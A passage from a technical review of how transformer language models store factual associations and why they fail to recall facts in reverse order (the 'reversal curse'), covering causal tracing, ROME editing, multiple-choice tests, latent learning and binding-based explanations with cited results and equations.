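2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer.

The effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more in the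 upper layers at the end of the prompt.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens between these two places by switching off parts of GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. When the model reaches "Tower", its early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at that position. For the subject "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in the vector included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers removed about 88 per cent of such tokens, while switching off attention removed less than 30 per cent.

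Information about the relation, "is in", first moves to the last position. Attention in the middle and upper layers then carries the requested attribute from the subject to that position. Blocking this step reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Attention also has to select the attribute, because the right one ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several such contributions add up to the answer. Some *attention heads*, the parallel units of an attention layer, read the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, including irrelevant ones such as "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads read only the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as the names of countries. After one-directional training, a reverse query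 might still raise the scores of names in general, but without the contribution that selects the right one. That would fit the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a fine-tuned model favoured names it had been trained to give as answers, whatever the description.

### The entry as an equation

A feed-forward layer first computes an activation pattern k and then multiplies it by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a *linear associative memory*. If the columns of K are all the keys and the columns of V are the matching values, then WK ≈ V. For the Eiffel Tower this gives

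W k = v

where k is computed at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and v is a vector that, once attention has carried it to the end of the prompt, raises the logit of "Paris". The same v also has to hold the tower's other attributes, because the model has not yet read which one the prompt asks for.

To test this picture, Meng and colleagues developed a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a single entry. Suppose the aim is to make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They compute the key k* by averaging the activation pattern at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 random openings. They then search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that position. The new matrix Ŵ has to map k* to v* while disturbing the other entries as little as possible:

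minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

W already minimises this error without the constraint. The difference between the two matrices therefore has to satisfy (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is a vector that the constraint determines. Solving for Ŵ gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. After such edits, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new object a higher probability than the old one, and did so in 96.4 per cent of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. The edits worked best when the key came from the last token of the subject, which supports the idea that this position triggers the entry.

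The formula also shows what the edit does to any other key k′. The layer's output for k′ changes by

s (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The value of s is 1 for the subject's own key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. The prompt "Paris is home to" produces a key from a different name in a different context, so s should be small. Even if s were 0.2, the layer would add only a fifth of a vector that favours "Paris" over "Seattle", which would not make "Space Needle" more likely.

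The object can't retrieve the subject because its key doesn't match the entry, and the entry's value would lead to the wrong name anyway. A correct reverse answer needs a second entry, with a key computed from "Paris" and a value that makes the first token of "Space Needle" more likely. Meng and colleagues describe their edits as directional, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

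Coda-Forno and colleagues compared such activation patterns directly, but at the position where the model gives its answer rather than at the entity's last token. Their models had learned to answer in both directions through masked training. Averaged over 20 facts, the pattern for a reverse query was far from the pattern for the matching forward query. Storing each fact as two separate entries would produce this result, but any two prompts that ask for different answers might also produce it.

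Attention heads store some facts too. Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined cases in GPT-2 XL where an attention layer's top-scoring token was the model's answer. In 30.2 per cent of these cases, they found a head whose weights linked a subject token to the answer. These links also have a direction. One head's strongest links included both "Illinois" to "Chicago" and "Chicago" to "Illinois", which are separate entries in its matrix. Ordinary text probably mentions this pair in both orders, so the example suggests a model can store both directions when it has seen both.

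### What the causal mask does during training

When a model trains on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris," the causal mask hides everything after "Tower" from that position, so the vector there depends only on the name and the text before it. At "in", the model has to predict "Paris". Gradient descent passes the error in this prediction back through attention to the position of "Tower" and adjusts the feed-forward weights that were active there. This creates an entry that leads from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris".

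At "Paris", the model has the whole sentence in context, but it is trained to predict the next token, which here is a full stop. Nothing in this task favours an entry that leads from "Paris" back to the tower. If the next sentence mentions the tower again, the model can copy the name from the earlier text, as it could in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The key at "Paris" also reflects the words before it, including "Eiffel Tower", which are missing from a reverse query.

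Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, make a similar argument from the causal mask. They found that in masked diffusion models the object's position can also serve as a key. They conclude that an autoregressive model, by contrast, forms no such key on the object side and has no built-in way to express a reverse association.

This holds for a fact that the model has seen in one order only, but not in general. An autoregressive model computes a vector at "Paris", and it can store an entry under that vector if some training text puts Paris before the tower. Coda-Forno and colleagues also got reverse recall from a model that kept its causal mask, by training it to restore a hidden source from a target earlier in the text. The mask makes the direction of storage follow the order of the text, which can put either the subject or the object first.

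### Reading a name and producing a name

Chughtai and colleagues give a further reason why the two directions are separate. To use "Eiffel Tower" as a cue, a model has to combine the input embeddings of several tokens into one representation. To give it as an answer, the model has to produce a vector that matches the output unembedding of the first token, then generate the rest of the name token by token. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence on the reversal curse "indirect and suggestive" because it comes from how models answer forward queries.

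They also point out that modern models keep separate input and output tables. This may contribute to the failure but can't be necessary for it. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 3, use one table for both, and Gemma 3 still scored near zero on Coda-Forno and colleagues' reverse queries after ordinary next-token training. Sharing a table gives a token the same vector in both roles, but the layers in between still have to map one entity to the other.

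### Does the subject or the order determine the key?

Meng and colleagues always put the subject in the prompt and made the object the answer. They describe the key as a representation of the subject, but their results would look the same if the key represented whichever entity came first.

Experiments with both orders can separate these explanations. The sentence "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" expresses the triple (Uriah Hawthorne, composed, *Abyssal Melodies*), whose object is the musical work. After training on sentences in this order, Berglund and colleagues' largest GPT-3 model retrieved the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. An object can therefore be an excellent cue if it comes first in the training sentence, whereas it would be a poor cue if models always stored facts under the subject.

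However, "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" is also the grammatical subject of its sentence. English usually puts the subject first, so most training sentences can't be used to tell whether position or grammatical role matters. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with reversed instructions avoids this problem. In "Answer X with Y" and "Answer with Y when you see X", neither X nor Y is the subject. X is the object of a verb in both, and Y follows "with" in both. Only their order differs, yet the models learned to respond to X with Y only from the first wording.

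Zhu and colleagues' experiments with invented families support the same conclusion, because the models could swap the roles of the two people as long as the names stayed in order. Accuracy on these swaps fell below 5 per cent when the training text covered 200,000 families. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, because adding layers raised accuracy again. The order of the names still explains the results better than the people's roles do.

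The key also need not be the first thing mentioned. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year comes first, but much of the recall runs through the last token of the player's name. When they replaced the vector at that token with one from a prompt about another year, the model shifted towards the player's club in that other year. A general vector for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The vector at the name therefore combines the player with the text before his name. The models also used a second route, in which information about the year passes directly to the last position.

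### How far the tracing evidence goes

Causal tracing shows that a vector carries information the answer depends on, but the weights that produced this information may be elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, the tracing effect was strongest outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods such as ROME usually work. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1 per cent.

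A successful edit therefore shows that a new entry can override the old answer, but not that the old fact was stored in the same place. This weakens claims that facts are stored in particular layers more than it weakens the argument about direction, because the causal mask applies in every layer.

Tracing also requires the model to answer the prompt correctly in the first place. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) notes that Meng and colleagues based their conclusion on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. When a model fails a reverse query, the right answer starts with almost no probability, so tracing cannot measure its loss or recovery and cannot show whether a weak reverse entry exists.

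Newer studies have found much the same route in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early feed-forward site at the last subject token and a late attention site at the answer in all four models it tested. *Behemoth* (2026), using entirely synthetic facts, found effects at the subject early on and at the final position later. But these studies also give the model the subject and ask for the object. Geva, Bastings and colleagues separately examined prompts in which the subject came later, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", and found that subject information moved at the same layers, but the model still had to answer with the object.

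An experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) comes closer to tracing the opposite direction. OLMo-2-13B, an autoregressive model, was given "the linguist will see the student" and had to complete "the student will be seen by the". The researchers transferred its internal vectors into a run in which an actor replaced the linguist, and measured how far the answer changed back to "linguist". The position whose vectors changed the answer shifted from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones. However, the prompt contained the fact, so the model could take "linguist" from there instead of recalling it from its weights. A direct test would train an autoregressive model on facts in both orders, give it the object, and trace how it retrieves the subject.

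## Is the reverse fact missing, or present but out of reach?

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have no stored link from her to Tom Cruise, or it may have one that the question doesn't trigger. Causal tracing can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have compared free recall with easier tasks.

### What each position predicts

If the reverse fact is missing, training created an entry from source to target and nothing that leads back. If it is present but out of reach, the weights do link the target to the source, but too weakly or in too specific a context for an ordinary question to use the link. The two positions seem to make different predictions about what happens when the model receives the target:

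| Test | Reverse fact missing | Reverse fact present but out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall of the source | Fails | Fails |
| Log-probability of the source | No higher than for another name | Probably somewhat higher |
| Multiple choice | No better than guessing | Better than guessing |
| A hint, such as the source's initials | Narrows the choice only as far as the hint itself does | Combines with the weak link to single out the source |
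| Written reasoning | Does not help | Can bring the fact to the surface |

The log-probability test suggests that the reverse fact is missing, since Berglund and colleagues found that the correct name was no more likely than a random one after training. They caution, however, that a model might have inferred the reverse fact and still not state it when asked, because language models learn to predict what people would write. Giving the model a list of possible answers should reduce this problem, because it then only has to choose one.

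### Choosing from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, ran this test with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. They fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on the name-first and description-first sets, then asked about every fact in both directions, as an open question and as a multiple-choice question. Each multiple-choice question had four options from the same set of 30 facts, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

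The table gives the results for two of these models and a larger one tested later. The open-question scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the response, and the multiple-choice scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Order in training | Open, forward | Open, reverse | Choice, forward | Choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
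| LLaMA3-8B | Description first | 86.1 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Description first | 94.2 | 5.8 | 22.3 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Name first | 94.8 | 3.3 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Description first | 95.8 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 |

The open questions show the usual reversal curse, but the multiple-choice results depend on whether the name or the description came first in training. When the name came first, the six smaller models picked the right name for a description 65 to 78 per cent of the time, although they scored below 4 per cent when they had to produce the name. When the description came first, their multiple-choice scores were close to chance in both directions. On these facts, Mistral-7B scored 94 per cent when asked directly who fitted a description, but 22 per cent when it had to pick the name from a list.

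Reluctance to state the fact does not explain the failures on open questions. When asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, a fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B confidently named Cora Bellingham instead of Daphne Barrington. Reluctance could explain this answer only if it applied to the correct name but not to the wrong one.

The models also cannot have just picked the option that had appeared most often alongside the question, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, that strategy would also have worked for facts stated with the description first.

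### Starting from names

Lin and colleagues propose that models have a *thinking bias*: they start recalling a fact from the names in a question. This works if the model learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of …", because it can recall a description for each name in the question and compare it with the one given there. If the description came before the name in training, the model can't recall anything from the names. It could start from the description instead, but apparently does not.

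To test this idea, they told four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. When the question gave a description and the options were names, the models began the fact with a name 70 to 97 per cent of the time. Unmodified chat models did the same on at least 90 per cent of questions about 149 real celebrities.

This may reflect how models write more than how they recall. Lin and colleagues found that the name was part of the grammatical subject in about 77 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia sentences containing a person's name. They suggest that such text could have caused the bias, but it could also teach a model to begin sentences with names, whatever it recalled first.

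Having the model write the fact down before choosing also made its reverse choices less accurate. For facts with the name first, LLaMA2-13B's accuracy at choosing the name fell from 70 to 49 per cent, while its accuracy at choosing the description rose from 67 to 96 per cent. This is probably because a model that starts its sentence with a name has picked an option before comparing it with the others. In one example, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then chose him instead of the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne.

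Lin and colleagues also looked inside the models, using a *saliency score* that estimates how much each attention connection contributes to the answer:

I = | Σₕ Aₕ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕ |

Here Aₕ contains the attention weights of head h, L is the loss on the answer, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A connection scores highly if it has a large weight and changing that weight would strongly affect the loss. In the middle and later layers, names contributed more to the answer than descriptions, whether they were in the question or among the options. But the researchers averaged the score over the tokens of each name or description, so words like "the" and "of" may have lowered the average for descriptions.

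The accuracy tests are more convincing. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names with ones about as long as the descriptions, the models still scored 52 to 61 per cent on facts with the name first and 23 to 28 per cent on facts with the description first. Name length doesn't explain the difference. With invented books, too, the models could use a fact in multiple-choice questions only if they had learned the title before the plot.

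### Attempts to train the bias away

Lin and colleagues then tried to improve the multiple-choice scores for facts written with the description first. Training for 20 passes instead of three left accuracy at the level of guessing. They also added a second group of celebrities, described in the same order, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about them. The models improved on new questions about the second group but not on questions about the first. Including the questions in the main training or adding them afterwards made little difference, as did including written reasoning in the answers.

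Training with a different objective, filling in blanks using the text on both sides, raised reverse scores on open questions to between 88 and 92 per cent for facts with the name first. For facts with the description first, multiple-choice accuracy stayed between 24 and 33 per cent. But the models still scored only 5 and 26 per cent at producing those descriptions from the names, so a model that starts from names would have had little information to use. The low multiple-choice accuracy therefore does not show that the bias is impossible to remove.

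### How a forward fact can answer a reverse question

Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a problem of backward recall than a failure to understand that A and B are equivalent. But a model can choose the right name without storing a link from the description to the name.

Suppose a model has learned only to predict descriptions from names, and a question gives the description B and four equally likely names. The model assigns B a probability of 0.9 after the first name and 0.01 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule,

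P(first name | B) = 0.25 × 0.9 / [0.25 × (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)] = 0.9 / 0.93 ≈ 0.97

The same calculation is intractable when every possible name is a candidate, but with a short list the forward fact is enough to identify the right name. With 30 names and the same probabilities, the result falls to 76 per cent, but the right name still ranks first by a wide margin. The main difficulty in free recall may therefore be producing candidates.

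A transformer could carry out a similar comparison without writing anything down. It can recall attributes of each person as it reads the list, and attention can then compare those attributes with the description. For the argument to hold, the model only has to use what it recalls about each name to choose between them, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule.

This explains why Lin and colleagues' models could choose names in reverse only if they had learned to go from names to descriptions. It does not explain why they failed on forward multiple-choice questions after learning the description first, because a model could recall the name directly and find it on the list. The bias towards names, or something else, must explain that failure.

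In Berglund and colleagues' log-probability test, the prompt did not include the names, and the correct name had no advantage. Models seem to need to read the names to make the comparison. However, the two experiments used different models and scoring, and the log-probability test could have missed a weak link.

Multiple-choice results therefore can't distinguish between the two positions in the way the table suggested. A high score shows that the model can *recognise* the source, which it may do using either a reverse entry or a forward one.

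### Recall or search?

Calderon and colleagues go further and conclude from their test on Wikipedia facts that the models had the reverse association but could not recall it. They argue that a model that knows a fact in only one direction should struggle with reverse questions in any format, but their models did well on reverse multiple-choice questions.

Calderon and colleagues may be right about many of these facts, since ordinary training text often states a fact in both orders. But they overlook the possibility that a model might check each option using the forward fact. Their best result on written reasoning has the same problem. In models trained to reason, reasoning gave access to 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that the models could not reach before, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of facts they had not stored. Because no fact in the test requires several steps of deduction,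 Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored fact.

However, their test of whether a fact is stored is a forward query. A model that answers a reverse query by proposing names and checking them also needs the forward fact, so reasoning should help more with stored facts whether the reverse fact is missing or present but out of reach. This search can take several steps even when the question involves only one fact.

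*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (April 2026) comes closer to separating recall from search. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach models to reason about facts in their weights. On pure reversal tasks, reasoning did not let the models invert a fact directly, but they still scored well above chance by generating possible answers and verifying them.

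This result is expected if the models have only forward entries and use them to search. It also shows that models can answer some reverse questions from their weights without a direct reverse link. But a weak reverse link could still help a model think of good candidates. Researchers could check this by looking at the first names the model proposes, before it verifies any of them. Without a reverse link or other clues, the right name should appear no earlier than it would by chance.

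### When the fact is in the prompt

GPT-3 could easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, and Zhu and colleagues found the same in their own experiments on training dynamics. These results show that a model can reverse a sentence in its prompt, but they don't show that training on a sentence also stores its reverse.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain the reversal curse. Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful later. The term comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, then went straight to the food or water they had ignored once they needed it. The paper argues that language models mostly lack this ability because training stores information in a form that suits the task at hand.

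They illustrate the argument with a model that has trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and predict these results:

| Text before the question | "Who did Plato teach?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Correct | Correct |
| None | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct answers show that the model has stored the forward fact and can reverse it when the fact is in the prompt. The model fails only when it has to recall the fact and reverse it at the same time.

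To test this, the researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations. For example, the fact "dax are fiercer than fep" implies the reversal "fep are meeker than dax". The training data contained all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals, and the researchers held back the other 200 reversals for the test. An eighth of the training sequences gave a fact together with its reversal.

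The ordinary model scored close to zero on the missing reversals. A second model did very well with the relevant training document in its prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did a larger training batch, so the benefit came from having the right fact in the prompt.

The model also had to learn how to use the retrieved text. When the researchers removed the training sequences that gave both versions of a fact together, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12 per cent, even with the right document in the prompt. These results suggest that knowing a reversal can depend on both having access to the original text and having learned to use it.

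These results do not show that the weights contain the reverse fact, because the missing information came from outside the weights. The researchers used *oracle retrieval*, in which the experimenter ensures that the right document is available, and they acknowledge that this avoids the hard problem of finding that document. A text search may find it easily, since it can look up a document by any name in it, regardless of the order in which the names appear. A model that has only its weights would first have to get from Aristotle to the sentence about Plato, which is the step that is difficult for it.

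### Learning a fact and learning how to retrieve it

A score of zero on free recall can still be misleading. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* using different *request forms*, their term for ways of asking for the same fact. "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:" are two request forms for X's capital.

Two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, were first trained on the same 1,000 facts about invented countries. One copy was given the facts only as statements. The other was given them in five forms, including questions, instructions and lines such as "Capital of A: B". Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, written only as statements.

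Both copies then completed more than 99 per cent of the new statements correctly. But when prompted with the list form "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy trained on statements scored 0.0 per cent and the other scored 97.7 per cent. The copy trained on statements still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

The first stage had taught a skill that carried over to other facts. That stage still helped when all its capitals were wrong (64 per cent on the list form) and when it used currencies instead of capitals (90 per cent). But the model scored only 16.5 per cent on the form "X's capital is", even after training on five forms.

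Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the *context state*, the vector at the last position before the answer. When they replaced the context state of the failing list form with one from a successful statement, in the copy trained on statements, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 per cent. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on statements from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent.

The replacement worked even when it did not contain the answer. A state from a question about another country's capital restored 95.1 per cent of answers, and one from a question about currencies restored 94.6 per cent. Random vectors restored none, and neither did replacing the vector at the country's name. Changing the colon in the list form to "is" also raised accuracy, to 94.8 per cent. The facts were already in the weights, but the original prompt did not trigger their recall.

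The researchers also prevented the problem during learning. In the second stage, they shifted the context state towards the states for other request forms, leaving the training sentences unchanged. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift. Accuracy was 94.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after training without a shift and 10 per cent after training with a random one.

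These experiments are strong evidence that a model can store a fact in a retrievable form and still score zero on a reasonable question about it. The main pattern also appeared in three other models with up to 1.5 billion weights, although one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already answered 60 per cent of list questions after training on statements alone.

Their relevance to the reversal curse is limited because every request form gives the country and asks for the capital. The country's name can always trigger the forward entry, and the context state only affects whether the model uses that entry. A reverse query gives the capital, which does not trigger the entry. A general context state could not supply the missing country either, because it has no information about which country goes with which capital.

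Training on other facts also seems to help much less with reversal. Training on a few request forms was enough to make new facts available in other forms, but training on the 19,800 reversed facts in Lampinen and colleagues' data did not make the remaining 200 available in reverse without retrieval. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that reversing a fact requires more than learning a new way to ask for it. This would also fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models that learn both directions seem to store them as separate entries.

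For isolated facts learned in one order, the evidence therefore favours the view that the model stores no reverse entry, though it can sometimes use the forward entry to recognise or search for the answer. To test this more directly, researchers could adapt Jang and colleagues' swap by taking the context state from a reverse query that the model answers correctly and inserting it into a failed reverse query about a different fact. If the model then gave the right name, the reverse link must have been in the weights. If it did not, the link could be missing or could need a different trigger.

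## Can a model learn reversal as a general rule?

A model can answer both the forward and the reverse query about a fact by memorising two sentences. Learning reversal as a general rule is harder, because after training on many facts in both orders, the model must answer reverse queries about new facts it was trained on in only one order. It can do this only if training on the other facts changed its weights so that an update on "A is B" also makes A more likely after B.

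A model can learn a general rule for reversing facts in its prompt and still be unable to apply it to facts in its weights. Zhu and colleagues tested models on invented families, using prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of" about people who did not appear in the training text. Accuracy rose sharply once the training text covered more than about 2,000 families, and reached 95 per cent with 10,000. Even a two-layer model could reach about 85 per cent. Yet the models did much worse when they had to recall a fact from their weights and reverse the names.

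Most attempts to teach models a general reversal rule for stored facts have failed. Five teams trained autoregressive models on some facts in both orders, but the models still almost never reversed facts they had seen in only one order (Berglund et al.; Golovneva et al.; Lampinen et al.; Coda-Forno et al.; Zhu et al., on training dynamics). However, two studies report success under special conditions.

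### Entities without names

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun first removed names by giving each entity and each relation a single learned vector, so the model had no words to read or write. The data covered six pairs of inverse relations. Facts about one group of entities appeared in both directions, while facts about a second, smaller group appeared in only one direction, chosen at random for each fact. They then tested the model on the missing directions.

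They scored the models by *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). The right answer earns 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores. A right answer ranked below first earns at most 1/2, so the accuracy, meaning the share of right answers ranked first, lies between 2 × MRR − 1 and the MRR.

With 50,000 entities in the first group, ordinary GPT-2-style transformers reached an MRR of 0.944 to 0.951, so they ranked the right entity first in at least 89 per cent of cases. With 2,500 entities, the MRR was between 0.81 and 0.89. Models with one layer did about as well as models with 18. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best test score from any checkpoint. But they are still far above chance, and the models used a standard architecture without a special objective or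 reversed copies of the test facts.

### The binding account

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Ordinary language models trained on this version reversed 0.0 per cent of the test facts, regardless of the models' depth or whether they used the same embedding table for input and output tokens.

Wang and Sun try to explain the difference using the *binding problem*, a question from cognitive science and neuroscience about how a network combines information spread across its parts into a single percept or concept. For example, a person who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and, elsewhere, about the centre of the French Revolution connects both descriptions to Paris. They conjecture that transformers are bad at this in two ways.

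One is *inconsistency*. A model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, and in its upper layers when it has to produce the name. Ordinary training doesn't require the two representations to match, so what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer may not help when her name appears in a question.

The other is *entanglement*. A transformer computes an entity's representation from its name using weights that all names share, so an update meant for one entity also changes others. Suppose a and b are the representations of two entities in the same training step, and α and β are the activation patterns that produce them in a feed-forward layer. Ignoring changes in the patterns themselves, a gradient step of size η changes a by

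Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term moves a in the direction that lowers the loss L. The second adds an update meant for b, and its size depends on how much the two patterns overlap. Two people called Smith may produce similar patterns even if they have nothing else in common. The problem should grow with depth, since each layer can add distortion.

### Predicting a concept instead of a word

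To test the first conjecture, Wang and Sun built a model that has to represent an entity in the same way in both roles. It follows the *Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, or JEPA, a design that predicts an internal representation of the missing part of an input instead of the input itself. The model has two parts:

- A *recognition module* reads each name and turns it into one vector.
- A *semantic module* takes the vectors of the subject and the relation and predicts the vector of the object.

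Training moves the prediction towards the recognition module's vector for the correct object and away from the vectors of other entities in the same batch. Because the same module encodes subjects and objects, learning "A is B" can also change the vector B will have when it appears in a question. In the table of logits, by contrast, training on "A B" left row B unchanged.

This model learned to reverse new facts, but its success depended heavily on depth. The table gives the MRR, averaged over three runs.

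| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The shallowest model ranked the right entity first in 73 to 86 per cent of cases, and the deepest in at most 23 per cent. Depth had no such effect when every entity had its own vector, so the decline seems to come from the names. More overlap between names also lowered the scores, and some of the deeper models scored almost zero when each token belonged to 20 entities instead of ten.

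Widening the layers from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little, but a *memory layer* helped much more. It is extremely wide, and each input activates only a few of its units, so different names have almost no activations in common. In effect, every name has its own vector again. The memory layer had about as many weights as the two wide transformer layers it was compared with (61.4 million against 61.1 million), so extra capacity does not explain the improvement. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary language model did not help, which suggests that removing entanglement is useful only once the model represents entities consistently.

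The same design could learn "Z equals 8" from the separate facts "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". The third fact trains the model to get from the numbers to Z, so finding the value of Z requires a reversal. The design achieved a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.718, while models that predicted words failed.

These experiments support the binding account but do not confirm it for ordinary language models. Wang and Sun did not measure the distance between a language model's two representations of an entity, or show that bringing them together inside such a model restores reversal. The JEPA design also changes the training objective, so consistency is not the only difference.

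It is also a long way from a working language model. The experimenters have to specify where each entity's name begins and ends. The model answers by comparing its prediction with the vectors of all known entities, so it never has to write a name. This makes the test closer to choosing from a very long list than to free recall. The memory layer relies on each name referring to exactly one entity, and Wang and Sun warn that the layer would be a hindrance if an entity had several names. They describe the underlying problems as far from solved.

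### A matrix for each relation

The other success came from an ordinary autoregressive transformer whose inputs and outputs were names. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with 206 million weights from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For each of 500 families, the training text included all 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For the other 500, it left out every "father" and "mother" fact, and the models were tested on these missing facts.

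The test requires reversal because the remaining relations lead only to spouses, siblings and children, and no chain of them leads from a child to a parent. The model has to use a fact such as "Jacob's son is Dalton" in the opposite direction.

Kim and colleagues trained 27 models that differed only in their random seed and in weight decay, which ranged from 0 to 6. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly, but every model with a weight decay below 1.0 failed the test. At higher values the outcome depended on the seed: some models scored near 100 per cent and others still failed. The researchers picked two models to study more closely, one that scored above 98 per cent and one that scored below 40 per cent. The lower score is probably little better than guessing, because the question includes the family name and each family has only three fathers.

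They then looked for a difference in how the two models represented people. In a *bilinear* structure, each relation r has a matrix M_r that scores any two people by combining their vectors:

f_r(s, o) = sᵀ M_r o

The score should be close to 1 if o is the r of s, and close to 0 otherwise. Such a matrix contains the inverse relation as well, because

sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s

so the *transpose* of M_r, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, scores the same pair from the other side. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" should therefore work for "wife". The bilinear model in Zhu and colleagues' theory had a single matrix for everything and did not use its transpose for reverse queries.

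To see whether the transformers had this structure, Kim and colleagues took the models' internal vectors at the last token of each name and used 125 families to fit a matrix for each relation. They then tested the matrices on 125 other families. In the successful model, the matrices picked the right person more than 95 per cent of the time in the best of the middle layers, compared with one-third for guessing. In the model that failed, the matrices did little better than guessing at any layer. The researchers also looked for a simpler structure, in which a relation is a fixed step from one vector to another and subtracting the step gives the inverse. The successful model had this structure only for husbands and wives.

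The transposes of the matrices also worked for the inverse relations, and multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave one that worked for "father". The transpose result adds little, because transposing any matrix that scores couples accurately gives the same scores with the two people swapped. The product result is better evidence of a common structure, because the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that products will work.

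### What happens after an edit

A model with this structure should also handle changes to a fact more consistently. Kim and colleagues made 50 separate edits to each model, each giving a woman a different husband from the same family, by fine-tuning the output weights of one feed-forward layer on a sentence stating the new fact. Models that had passed the reversal test and models that had failed it both learned the new husband almost perfectly. In those that had passed, the change usually carried over to related facts, such as who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was. In those that had failed, the change hardly spread, and the edits did more damage to unrelated facts.

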